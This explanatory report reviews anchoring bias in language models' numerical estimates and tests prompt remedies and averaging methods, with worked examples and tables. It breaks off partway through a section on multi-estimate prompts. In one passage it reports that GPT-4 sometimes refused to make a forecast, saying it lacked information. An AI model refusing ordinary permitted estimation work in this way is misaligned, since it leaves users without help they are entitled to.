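# Techniques for reducing anchoring in language model numerical judgments

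## What an anchoring shift is and how a remedy is tested

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical estimate to shift toward a number presented earlier. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have measured it in language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The best-known human demonstration of anchoring dates from 1974, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the UN was higher or lower than a number from a wheel of fortune, which carried no information about the UN. They then asked for a best estimate. People who had seen 65 answered 45% on average, and people who had seen 10 answered 25%, according to *Anchoring effect* by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack.

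Language models show a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) wrote questions such as how much water the world's avocado growers use in a year (the true figure is about 6.9 billion cubic metres). Before asking for the figure, they asked the model whether it was higher or lower than 3.65 billion or, in other runs, 10.85 billion. Over 60 such questions, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved by about a third of the distance between the low and high numbers.

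In both examples, the number that influences the answer is the *anchor*. The *baseline answer* is the same model's answer when the prompt contains no anchor. The *anchoring shift* is the difference an anchor makes to the answer. Researchers measure it by comparing the answer given with an anchor to the baseline answer, or by comparing the answers given with a high and a low anchor.

Anchors differ in how much they deserve attention. An *irrelevant anchor*, such as a random draw, carries no information about the quantity in question. An *informative anchor* arrives as evidence: an expert's prediction, say, or the listing price that estate agents see before they value a house. The same number can play either part, and Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, built an experiment on that fact. Each question came with no anchor, with a high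 or low number from an unrelated random-number generator, or with the identical high or low number from a "reliable reference source". Any difference between the generator and the source then comes from the label, since the numbers are the same. (Whether a model errs when it uses an informative anchor is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Two ways to present the anchor

Most experiments use the format of the UN study, which this report calls the *comparison format*. The experimenter asks whether the quantity is higher or lower than the anchor, gets a one-word reply, and then asks for an estimate. For example, Huang and colleagues ask a model whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. After the model answers "Higher" or "Lower", they ask in the next turn of the same conversation how many fjords there are. The anchor and the model's reply are still in its context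 when it produces the estimate.

The *unrelated-number format* leaves out the comparison. The prompt mentions an unrelated number before asking the question, for example by saying that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asking how much a pelican weighs. The format goes back to *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996), which tested whether a number could influence people who had no reason to treat it as a candidate answer. In one experiment, students received an "ID number" between 1928 and 1935 on a sticky note and later guessed how many physicians the local phone book listed. Students who had only checked the colour of the ink gave somewhat higher guesses than students with no number (a correlation of 0.16 between condition and answer). The effect was much larger (0.48) for students who had compared the ID number with the number of physicians. Much of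 the effect comes from the comparison, so the unrelated-number format is an easier test for a remedy.

Anchoring is usually measured differently in the two formats. In the comparison format, experimenters use a high anchor and a low one and measure the gap between the answers. For unrelated numbers, Huang and colleagues used a single anchor per question and calculated the average size of the difference between the anchored and unanchored answers, as a fraction of the unanchored answer. This measure is above zero even when the anchor has no effect, because a model that samples its answers at random will give somewhat different numbers on two runs of the same prompt.

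### The anchoring index

A raw shift is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the anchors were. The usual solution is the *anchoring index*:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{answer under high anchor} - \text{answer under low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the answers moved as far as the anchors did, as they would if the model copied the anchors. For the UN study, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Huang and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range in human experiments.

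Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to estimate how many islands a lake contains. Its baseline answer is 240. After a low anchor of 100 it answers 200 on average, and after a high anchor of 500 it answers 360. The researchers then add a remedy to the prompt and run everything again.

| | Answer after low anchor (100) | Answer after high anchor (500) | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
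| No remedy | 200 | 360 | 160 | 160 / 400 = 0.40 |
| With remedy | 220 | 300 | 80 | 80 / 400 = 0.20 |

The remedy has halved the anchoring effect. If the high anchor had been 900 and the answer to it 520, the gap without a remedy would have doubled to 320, but the index would still have been 0.40. The index, unlike the raw shift, can therefore be used to compare questions with very different anchors.

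The baseline answer shows which anchor had the larger effect, which the index does not. In the example without a remedy, the low anchor moved the answer by 40 out of a possible 140, and the high anchor moved it by 120 out of a possible 260. The high anchor had the stronger effect, as Kahneman and Karen Jacowitz also found in people. A remedy can change the baseline answer too. If a prompt that asks for careful thought raises the unanchored estimate from 240 to 300, part of any change in the anchored answers is unrelated to anchoring, so a good experiment also tests the remedy with no anchor present.

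Researchers choose anchors and calculate the index in different ways. Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the method in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchors, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. Jhang instead sets the anchors by multiplying and dividing the true value by 1.5, and computes the index on logarithms of the answers and anchors, so that being too high by a given factor counts the same as being too low by it. On that scale, the island example without a remedy gives 0.37 instead of 0.40. Huang and colleagues take medians after discarding the largest and smallest 15% of answers, and they ignore the sign of the result. Without the sign, a technique that overcorrects, so that high anchors produce lower answers than low ones, can get the same score as a technique that leaves some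 of the original pull in place.

### Why "still significant" does not mean "no effect"

A significance test is a reasonable way to establish that anchoring exists. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, call a model's answers biased when the answers under the high and low hints differ significantly, and in the same direction as the hints. This criterion becomes a problem when someone applies it to a remedy and concludes that the remedy failed because the difference is still significant.

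If the island example used 100 runs per anchor, and the answers for each anchor had a standard deviation of 40, the standard error of the gap would be about 5.7. The gap of 160 without the remedy would be 28 standard errors from zero, and the gap of 80 with the remedy would be 14. Both are highly significant, even though the remedy removed half the shift. Even a remedy that cut the gap to 12, an index of 0.03, would leave a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Running a language model many times costs little, so experimenters can make almost any leftover shift significant by adding runs. With only five runs per anchor, however, a gap of 50 would not reach significance, and a careless reader could conclude that the remedy had eliminated anchoring.

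Researchers judge the remedy by the change in the index, here from 0.40 to 0.20, and the uncertainty about that change. The gap shrank by 80 with a standard error of 8, which is clear evidence that the remedy had an effect on this question. Repeating the same question doesn't show whether the remedy affects others, so researchers need many questions as well as many runs.

Wilson and colleagues encountered the same problem in people. They warned students in several ways that a number they had seen could distort their estimates, and asked them to avoid this. Every warned group still gave significantly higher estimates of the number of physicians than students who saw no number, who averaged 219, and Wilson and colleagues described the warnings as unsuccessful. But students who were warned after estimating, and could then revise, lowered their estimates significantly from an average of 745.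 Groups told beforehand that a large number would raise their estimates averaged between 487 and 539, compared with 641 for a group wrongly told that it would lower them. Some of this may be students doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Still, the warnings most likely reduced the shift but left a large part of it in place.

Counting anchored questions can also hide a change. Huang and colleagues count a question as clearly anchored if the difference is significant and the index is above 0.4, which is better than using significance alone because it excludes tiny shifts. But a remedy that lowers a question's index from 0.80 to 0.45 doesn't change the count, while one that lowers it from 0.41 to 0.39 does. When an experiment reports both the average index and the count, the average index is the better measure of how much a remedy reduced anchoring.

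### A smaller shift is not a more accurate answer

The anchoring index is calculated without the true value, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose the lake really has 400 islands. A perfect remedy would make the model give its baseline answer of 240 whatever the anchor, for an index of 0 and an error of 160. Without the remedy, the model that saw the high anchor answered 360, an error of only 40. The remedy would remove the anchoring but make that answer less accurate, because the baseline was too low and the high anchor happened to move the answer closer to the true value.

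Language models can resist an anchor and still be inaccurate. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models counted the errors in a passage, sometimes after a prompt that supplied a true or misleading count. On the study's own measure of sensitivity to the supplied count, GPT-5.4 reached 1.93 when the prompt understated the number of errors. Google's Gemini 3.1 never rose above 0.12, but the Gemini models kept reporting too few errors even when the prompt gave them the correct count. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar finding by Owusu and Feldman (2026) for numerical estimates: models can resist an anchor while being confidently wrong, and models with low confidence can give way to one even when their answers are accurate.

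So a test of a remedy needs to measure both the shift and the error. Many experiments report only the shift, which means their results support claims only about susceptibility to anchoring.

### What deliberate thought should do, on two accounts

Many remedies amount to making the estimator think harder. Whether that should help depends on why anchoring happens, and the two main psychological accounts lead to opposite predictions.

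Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as *insufficient adjustment*. A person starts from the anchor and, if it seems implausible, moves away from it until they reach a value that seems acceptable. They therefore stop at the edge of the acceptable range nearest the anchor. Someone who estimates the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, know that this is too warm, and not go down far enough. On this account, more time and effort should lead to more adjustment and a smaller shift. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, expressed the idea as a formula, in which adjustment grows with time until the person runs out of steps, and tested it in four experiments with 898 people. Time limits did not increase anchoring in any of them, but the tests have weaknesses. In an experiment on river lengths, people with a time limit took less than half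 as long as the others (a median of 124 seconds against 266) but did not report feeling more time pressure. In two of the other experiments, the anchoring effect disappeared, which left little for a time limit to change.

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack developed the rival account, *selective accessibility*, in which the shift begins during the comparison with the anchor. A person asked whether the African share of the UN is above or below 65% tests the possibility that it *is* 65% and recalls knowledge that fits, such as that Africa is a huge continent with more countries than one can easily remember. That knowledge is still fresh when the person makes the estimate, and it pushes the estimate up. In one of their experiments, people who had compared the average price of a German car with a high anchor were then quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", while those given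 a low anchor were quicker to recognise words for cheap cars. On this account, more thought can enlarge the shift because it produces more knowledge that fits the anchor. Mussweiler and colleagues cite a study in which people in a sad mood, who tend to think more elaborately, showed more anchoring than people in a neutral one. Thinking should help only when it brings up reasons against the anchor, as when people deliberately consider the opposite.

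Recent human evidence leans against selective accessibility, which Röseler and colleagues regard as already falsified by earlier work. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found that people anchored more under mental load, as expected if moving away from an anchor takes effort. The overall results fitted adjustment, or plain noise in people's judgments, better than selective accessibility. Given the null results on time pressure, the case that deliberate thought reduces anchoring in people is plausible but not strong. Neither account describes how a language model works internally, but they suggest that reasoning written out before an answer could either move the estimate away from the anchor or add reasons for staying near it.

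### Warnings and incentives in people, and their counterparts for models

The older view among psychologists was that almost nothing reduces anchoring. In one of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, offering a dinner for two as a prize for the most accurate guess did not reduce the shift, and Mussweiler and colleagues list warnings and rewards among the remedies that do not work.

The recent meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is more encouraging. It pools 2,601 effect sizes and finds a large average effect of about 0.83 standard deviations, but reduced or null effects when experimenters offered incentives, tried to debias people, or used a random number as the anchor. A meta-analysis mostly compares separate experiments, which may also differ in other ways. The metastudy varied these factors within a single design and found that debiasing reduced anchoring, while incentives had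 little or no effect. Telling people about the problem therefore seems to help somewhat, but paying them for accuracy probably does little.

For a language model, the closest equivalent of a warning is an *ignore instruction*, a sentence in the prompt telling the model to disregard the anchor. Deliberate thought has several equivalents. *Chain-of-thought prompting* asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Self-reflection* asks a model to review and revise its own answer, sometimes in a single sentence telling it to rethink and be more accurate. Developers train a *reasoning model* to reason at length before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks it to.

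## Step-by-step, "ignore" and reflection prompts on questions with expert predictions

In 2024 Nguyen tested chain-of-thought prompting and an early ignore instruction, "Ignore our previous conversation but remember your role", on five finance questions. According to Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun's summary of the study in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, neither prompt reduced the shift consistently across models. Five questions are too few to distinguish a weak effect from no effect. The ignore instruction, taken literally, covers everything earlier in the conversation, including any useful facts, and it doesn't mention the anchor.

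Lou and Sun ran a larger test, released in December 2024 and published in a journal in 2026. They put 62 forecasting questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On the 12 questions where the anchor was a player's prediction, they tried four prompts and concluded that none was sufficient to mitigate anchoring. The results are dated, since OpenAI has long since replaced all three models, but researchers still cite the conclusion. Jhang wrote in November 2026 that anchoring in the stronger GPT models resisted chain-of-thought and ignore instructions, but the published numbers support only a weaker claim.

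### The forecasting questions

The questions come from Play the Future, a game whose players predict things like the weather, stock prices and flight times. Taha Yasseri had already used these questions to study anchoring in people. Each question has three hints. The first is normally a relevant fact and appears in every prompt. The other two are a low and a high anchor, and in the basic experiment a prompt includes at most one of them.

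One question mentions a beer festival in Ottawa and asks what the temperature there will be at 1 pm on Sunday. Lou and Sun ran three versions of it, all of which included the first hint, that the temperature at the same time the previous Sunday was 68°F. One version gave only that hint, one added a low anchor, a prediction of 60°F from "Tom from PTF" (the game's initials), and one added a high anchor, a prediction of 76°F. They ran each version 30 times on each model at a temperature setting of 0.8, which leaves a fair amount of randomness in the output. They asked for an "educated guess" because GPT-4 sometimes refused to make a prediction, saying it did not have enough information.

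The version without a prediction provides the baseline answer, but its prompt still includes last Sunday's temperature of 68°F. That number is the same in all three versions, so it can't cause a gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers. However, it gives the model a sensible basis for its estimate, which probably weakens the anchors' effect.

The stronger models seem to have used the first hint as evidence rather than simply copying it. In eight of the 62 questions, the hint had little to do with the answer. For example, one question gave the number of subscribers to an online forum and asked how many upvotes a single post would get. The answers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o varied widely from run to run on those eight questions, while on the other 54 the two models mostly gave the same number 30 times in a row.

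In 42 of those 54 questions, the anchors were facts, such as the lowest and highest price of a stock on the previous Tuesday. In the other 12, they were predictions like Tom's. Testing three models gave 162 gaps between high-anchor and low-anchor answers, and in 151 of them the high anchor produced the higher answer. GPT-3.5 produced nine of the 11 exceptions, from which Lou and Sun inferred that anchors bias stronger models more consistently. Aksoy (2025), in *Review of "Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models"*, objected that a model with less random answers will look more consistent whether or not it is more biased. That seems right, because random variation can flip the sign of a small gap and GPT-3.5's answers varied more, so the count of exceptions is weak evidence of which model moved further.

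All 36 gaps on the prediction questions were in the direction of the anchors. These questions were reasonable for testing remedies because each one had a shift to remove.

### The four prompts

Lou and Sun compared their basic prompt with four alternatives:

- In the chain-of-thought version, the model reasons step by step before it gives a number.
- In the principles-first version (Lou and Sun call it "Thoughts of Principles"), the model first sets out the general principles that bear on the question and then applies them. For the Ottawa question these might include the usual weather for the season and how much temperatures change from week to week.
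- In the ignore version, Lou and Sun tell the model to disregard the anchor. This prompt also asks for principles first, so it combines two changes.
- In the reflection version, the model reviews its own answer and revises it.

They also tried showing the model both predictions together, a remedy that belongs with averaging over opposing anchors.

A player's prediction is an informative anchor, and that affects what each prompt can be expected to do. A careful forecaster who knows that last Sunday was 68°F and that Tom expects 60°F might well go a little below 68. Nothing in a request for steps, principles or a second look implies that Tom's prediction is worthless, so a model could follow any of those three prompts perfectly and still give different answers after 60 and after 76. The ignore instruction is different. A model that obeyed it would give its baseline answer both times, and any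 gap that remained would be a failure to follow the instruction. Lou and Sun hold all four prompts to this stricter standard, which only the ignore prompt asks the model to meet. (Aksoy made a related complaint, that the paper barely explains why prompts designed to improve reasoning should reduce a bias.)

### One question worked through

The Ottawa question shows how their method treats a partial success. The hints below are the real ones, and the answers are invented.

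Suppose GPT-4o answers with the average of last Sunday's temperature and the prediction it is given. It answers 64 after the prediction of 60 and 72 after the prediction of 76. The answers are 8 degrees apart and the predictions are 16 degrees apart, so the anchoring index is 8/16, or 0.5.

Now suppose the answers with the reflection prompt are 66 and 70. The gap is 4 and the index is 0.25, so reflection has halved the shift. If the answers with the ignore prompt are 62 and 74, the gap is 12 and the index is 0.75, so that prompt has made anchoring worse by increasing the shift by half.

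Lou and Sun's significance test would not distinguish a prompt that leaves a gap of 4 degrees from one that leaves a gap of 12. If the model gives nearly the same number in every run, both gaps have p-values close to zero, and both prompts would count as failures.

### How often the gap narrowed

A better comparison sets the gap under each prompt against the gap for the same question under the basic prompt. Lou and Sun published both sets of gaps for GPT-4o and GPT-4. On the 12 questions, they narrowed or widened as follows:

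| Prompt | GPT-4o: narrower | GPT-4o: wider | GPT-4o: same | GPT-4: narrower | GPT-4: wider | GPT-4: same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Principles first | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Ignore | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Reflection | 8 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Reflection did best, narrowing the gap on two-thirds of the questions for GPT-4o and three-quarters for GPT-4. The ignore instruction did worst on GPT-4o, widening the gap on nine of the 12 questions, but made no clear difference on GPT-4. Chain-of-thought prompting tended to widen the gap on one model and narrow it on the other, an inconsistency similar to the one Nguyen found. The principles-first prompt narrowed the gap on about as many questions as it widened it, with the same split on both models.

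None of these results is strong evidence. Almost any edit to a prompt will change some answers, so adding a sentence unrelated to anchoring would also narrow some gaps and widen others, and none of the four prompts controls for this. The most uneven split in the table is nine to three. If a prompt were equally likely to narrow or widen each gap, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time in a single comparison, and the table has eight comparisons.

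The evidence for reflection is slightly stronger because it narrowed the gap more often than not on both models, in 17 of 24 comparisons overall. If those comparisons were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Both models answered the same 12 questions, so the real evidence is weaker than that, but it's enough to make reflection worth testing again with more questions.

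With only twelve questions, a useful remedy could also easily have been missed. A test based on these counts needs a split of at least ten to two to reach the usual 5% significance level. A prompt that narrows the gap on three out of four questions on average would produce such a split only about 39% of the time.

The counts also give a tiny change the same weight as a large one. The average change in the anchoring index over the 12 questions would be a better measure, but Lou and Sun did not test the change in this or any other way.

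### Did the ignore instruction make things worse?

The ignore prompt also asks for principles, so its fairest comparison is the principles-first prompt. On GPT-4o, seven gaps were narrower than under the basic prompt when Lou and Sun asked for principles alone, but only three were when they added the ignore instruction. If that difference is more than chance, the instruction to disregard the prediction is the likely cause. On GPT-4, the two prompts gave almost identical counts.

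Telling a model to ignore an expert's prediction could plausibly backfire because the instruction has to mention the prediction. This draws attention to the expert and puts a second reference to the anchor into the prompt, so the model may give the anchor more weight. The GPT-4o counts fit this explanation but the GPT-4 counts don't, so on these data it is only a guess.

### What the p-values can and cannot support

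Lou and Sun base their conclusion on p-values within each condition, which are even less informative here than usual. When the prompt contained only the first hint, GPT-4 and GPT-4o's answers barely varied in 78 of 108 cases (54 questions on two models). If the answers after an anchor are similarly stable, 30 runs contain little more information than one, and almost any gap will be statistically significant.

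Another criticism of the statistics, from Aksoy, is that Lou and Sun ran dozens of t-tests without correcting for their number. A correction would make the results for individual questions less certain, but it would not threaten the overall pattern of anchoring. If anchors had no effect, 162 tests at the 5% level would produce about eight false positives, half of them in the wrong direction, and about half of all the gaps would run against the anchors, whereas only 11 did.

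Aksoy and a second reviewer, O'Sullivan (2025), noted that Lou and Sun used a single set of questions and few models, all from the GPT family. This weakens the evidence on the remedies much more than the evidence on anchoring itself, because they tested the remedies on only 12 questions, and two of the four prompts had conflicting results across the two GPT models in the table.

Lou and Sun are right that none of the four prompts reliably removed the shift. That doesn't mean the prompts had no effect, although Aksoy accepted that they were "ineffective". The data are compatible with the reflection prompt removing enough of the shift to be useful, and with the ignore prompt increasing the shift on GPT-4o.

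### Similar prompts on newer models

Few studies have tested these prompts on newer models. Jhang measured anchoring in models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but used an ignore instruction only in a separate experiment on hindsight, where the model had to set aside a known outcome. Two other studies from 2026 tested prompts against numerical anchors, but on different tasks from Lou and Sun's.

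*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) studied models that grade other models' writing from 0 to 5. In the anchored condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers chose this score without regard to the text's quality and did not disclose this in the prompt. All the prior scores were below 4, the passing mark.

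They tested two remedies on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, by having it grade a single summary. One was a chain-of-thought prompt that required a separate analysis of each grading criterion. The other was a warning that included the sentence "Disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata." For each prompt, they ran 100 gradings without the revision details and 100 at each of four prior scores, from 1.0 to 3.9. Unlike Lou and Sun, they measured each remedy against its own baseline and reported a margin of error for each shift.

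| Prompt | Average score, no prior score | Average score, with a prior score | Shift | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

The shift is the difference between the first two columns. The slope is how much the grade rises for each extra point of prior score, so it is effectively an anchoring index calculated from four anchors instead of two.

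Chain-of-thought prompting made anchoring worse on both measures. The shift grew by almost half, well beyond the margin of error for repeated runs, and the slope nearly doubled. The larger shift came from a change in the baseline. Without a prior score in the prompt, step-by-step analysis raised the grade by about 0.2, and the revision details cancelled that increase. With a prior score, the grades hardly changed (3.817 without chain-of-thought prompting and 3.825 with it), so an experiment that looked only at the anchored grades would have found almost no effect.

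The warning did not change the shift from the baseline, which Kapetanovic and colleagues chose as their main measure, so they conclude that it failed. It worked completely when judged by the slope, since prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 now led to practically the same grade. They caution that the flat slope does not mean the bias was removed, and they are right that the grade was still almost half a point too low.

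But the shift isn't due to the number alone. The anchored prompt also included an attempt number and a statement that the text was a revision, and either could lower a grade. On a different text, a piece of creative writing, mentioning a revision alone lowered GPT-4.1's average from 5.00 to 4.80, and the full set of details lowered it to 4.36. Most likely, the warning stopped the model from using the value of the prior score, but the model still graded more harshly because the text had apparently failed before. That is a success for someone who wants high and low anchors to give the same answer, but not for someone who wants the grade the text would have received on its own. The warning result comes from one summary, so it may not hold even for other summaries.

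Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested the prompts on a classification task, using 219 business messages that an older model had labeled correctly. When the prompt supplied a wrong earlier label, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label. This is the study's best evidence that a warning can help, because the researchers directly compared the wrong label's effect with and without the warning and found a difference of 7.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 13.7). Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy to 68% even without a wrong label, and to 63% with one. However, the model was choosing among three labels in this task, not estimating a number.

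Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested nearly the reverse of an ignore instruction by adding a line that told the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and five business scenarios in which the model picked its estimate from a numbered scale. The anchor moved the average choice by about 16% of the scale's length without the added line, and including the line reduced this shift by 1.5 percentage points, or roughly a tenth. The shift shrank in all five scenarios and on five of the seven models, but grew on DeepSeek-V3.

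With only five scenarios, the result just misses significance (p = 0.057). Kraishan calls the line easy to add and worth testing, which seems fair for an effect this small. The result is mainly useful for judging the idea that ignore instructions backfire by drawing attention to the anchor. Restating a number draws at least as much attention to it, yet doing so slightly reduced the shift. The warning to GPT-4.1 also named the prior scores, and the grades stopped following them. Mentioning an anchor again is therefore probably not enough to strengthen it. If the wider gaps on GPT-4o were more than chance, the cause may be more specific, such as the conflict between being given an expert's prediction and being told not to use it. An experimenter could check this by adding a sentence that mentions the prediction without telling the model to ignore it.

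## Averaging over opposing anchors and over several estimates

The prompts in the previous section leave the model with a single anchor and ask it to handle that anchor better. Another group of remedies tries to make the errors cancel, either by adding an anchor on the other side or by collecting more than one estimate. It's easy to call all of these "averaging", but they are three different procedures:

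- In a *both-anchors prompt*, the model sees the high and the low anchor together and gives one answer. Any balancing happens inside the model.
- For a *separate-run average*, the model answers once after the high anchor and once after the low anchor, in unconnected conversations, and the experimenter averages the two answers.
- In a *multi-estimate prompt*, the model sees at most one anchor and gives several estimates in a single reply, which the experimenter then averages.

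A result for one procedure provides little evidence about the others. When opposing anchors are used in separate runs, the model never sees both, so it can't detect that they disagree. A prompt that asks for several estimates has no second anchor to offset the first, so the first may shift all the estimates in the same direction.

### When two anchored answers cancel out

The separate-run average is the easiest of the three to analyse. Let $B$ be the baseline answer, $L$ the low anchor and $H$ the high anchor. Suppose each anchor moves the answer some fraction of the way from the baseline to the anchor, $k_L$ for the low one and $k_H$ for the high one. The two answers are then

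$$y_L = B - k_L(B - L), \qquad y_H = B + k_H(H - B)$$

and their average is

$$\frac{y_L + y_H}{2} = B + \frac{k_H(H - B) - k_L(B - L)}{2}$$

The average equals the baseline only if the high anchor raises the estimate as much as the low anchor lowers it. This happens reliably when the two anchors are equally far from the baseline and each shifts the estimate by the same fraction of that distance. The shifts can also cancel if the more distant anchor has a proportionally smaller fraction, but an experimenter could arrange that only by already knowing the baseline and both fractions.

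The invented lake from the first section meets neither condition. Its baseline was 240 islands, and the model answered 200 after an anchor of 100 and 360 after an anchor of 500. The average of the two answers is 280, which is 40 too high. That is much closer to the baseline than the answer after the high anchor, which was 120 too high, but no closer than the answer after the low anchor, which was 40 too low. If high anchors generally pull models harder, as they do people, separate-run averages will tend to be too high even when the anchors are perfectly placed.

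When the two pulls are equal, the formula becomes simpler:

$$\frac{y_L + y_H}{2} = B + k\left(\frac{L + H}{2} - B\right)$$

The average of the two answers is the answer the model would give after a single anchor at their midpoint. Averaging therefore replaces two badly placed anchors with one that may happen to be well placed, but it leaves the model just as susceptible to anchors. With a pull of 0.4, raising both anchors by 100 would raise the average by 40, just as raising a single anchor by 100 would raise a single answer by 40.

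The usual anchoring index can't detect this problem. Every average includes both anchors, so there is no gap between high-anchor and low-anchor answers to measure. The index would be zero by construction, even for the lake. A fair test has to compare the average with the baseline answer, or shift both anchors in the same direction and see whether the average shifts too.

Averaging more runs with the same anchor doesn't remove its effect either. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) explains that pooling forecasts helps because forecasters make partly independent errors, which averaging cancels while keeping whatever the forecasters share. In that paper the shared part is a useful signal, but averaging also preserves a shared mistake. A hundred answers after the lake's high anchor would average out the random variation and give a very precise but still anchored estimate of 360.

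The choice of average also matters for quantities that people judge in proportions. Suppose the anchors for the lake were 24 and 2,400, a tenth of the baseline and ten times it, and each pulled the answer 40% of the way on a logarithmic scale. The answers would be about 96 and 603. Their ordinary average is 349, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 240, the baseline. The two averages nearly agree when the anchors are only 50% away from the baseline, so the choice matters mostly for very wide pairs.

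### Both predictions in one prompt

Lou and Sun tested a prompt containing both anchors on the 12 questions whose anchors were players' predictions. On eight of them, GPT-4's baseline answer lay between the two predictions, and its answer to the new prompt landed near that baseline. On the other four, both predictions lay on the same side of the baseline, and the prompt failed to reduce anchoring. Lou and Sun conclude that reducing anchoring requires hints from many angles, so that a model doesn't depend on any one of them.

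The eight successes are less informative than they look. In the Ottawa question, the midpoint of the two predictions is 68°F, which was also last Sunday's temperature. A model would answer 68 if it ignored both predictions and repeated last Sunday's temperature, or if it just averaged the two predictions. An answer near the baseline therefore can't show that the second prediction removed the first one's influence.

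The four failures distinguish these possibilities better. If GPT-4 had ignored both predictions because they disagreed, it would have stayed near its baseline on those questions too. It didn't, which suggests that it was still using the predictions, and that they cancelled only when they lay on opposite sides of its baseline. The simplified formula, which treats the midpoint of the predictions as a single anchor, fits this pattern.

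Whether the four cases are failures depends on the goal. If two forecasters both predict a higher figure than the model does, it makes sense for the model to raise its estimate. The prompt failed, however, if the goal was to get the answer the model would have given alone. Lou and Sun's advice to collect hints from many angles is reasonable for forecasting, but their data support it as a remedy for anchoring only where the hints balance.

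The same questions give a rough idea of how averaging answers from separate runs would have performed, though Lou and Sun did not propose this remedy. The averages in the table were calculated for this report from GPT-4's answers after each prediction under the chain-of-thought prompt.

| | Answers after the two predictions | Average | Baseline answer | Average compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
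| Question 7 | 81.93 and 74.70 | 78.3 | 78.00 | 0.4% higher |
| Question 6 | 522,600 and 381,525 | 452,063 | 234,700 | 93% higher |

On question 7, one answer was about 5% too high and the other about 4% too low, so averaging them nearly cancelled the errors. On question 6, both answers were far above the baseline, so the errors did not cancel. The average was closer to the baseline than the higher answer but farther from it than the lower one, which was 63% above the baseline. No other weighting could have brought the average below the lower answer, because a weighted average of two numbers always lies between them.

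These two questions illustrate the algebra but don't show how often the method works. Chain-of-thought prompting can also change an answer by itself, so averages from the basic prompt might differ. No published experiment seems to have run a language model separately under opposing anchors and tested whether averaging the answers reduces anchoring. Recent studies of pooling have examined accuracy instead. For example, *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) compares repeated estimates from one model with estimates pooled over several models.

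### Five estimates in one reply

Jhang's November 2026 experiment is the main test of the multi-estimate prompt, and it used much newer models than GPT-4. It had 50 factual questions, 30 of them from Huang and colleagues' set. The anchors were the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, so a true value of 240 would give anchors of 360 and 160. The model gave one number in the *direct format*. In the *multi-estimate format*, it gave five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was, and Jhang took the weighted average.

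Averaging several estimates can leave the answer almost unchanged, as in one of Jhang's recorded replies from an experiment on probabilities with no anchor. GPT-6.1 Sol had to judge how likely it was that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked directly, it answered 2%. Asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with the largest weights on 1% and 2%, and the weighted average was 1.925%.

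Jhang tested five models, one of them at two settings. The table gives the anchoring index for irrelevant anchors. The first column of figures comes from a screening test described below.

| Model | Facts already known | Index, one estimate | Index, five estimates | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.05) |
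| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.61 (−1.99 to 0.77) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 (−0.79 to 1.10) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.00) |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba run with thinking mode off, changed the most. Its index fell from 0.95, which is almost full copying, to 0.34. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the index rose from 0.04 to 0.20. The index was already close to zero in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the remedy had almost nothing to remove.

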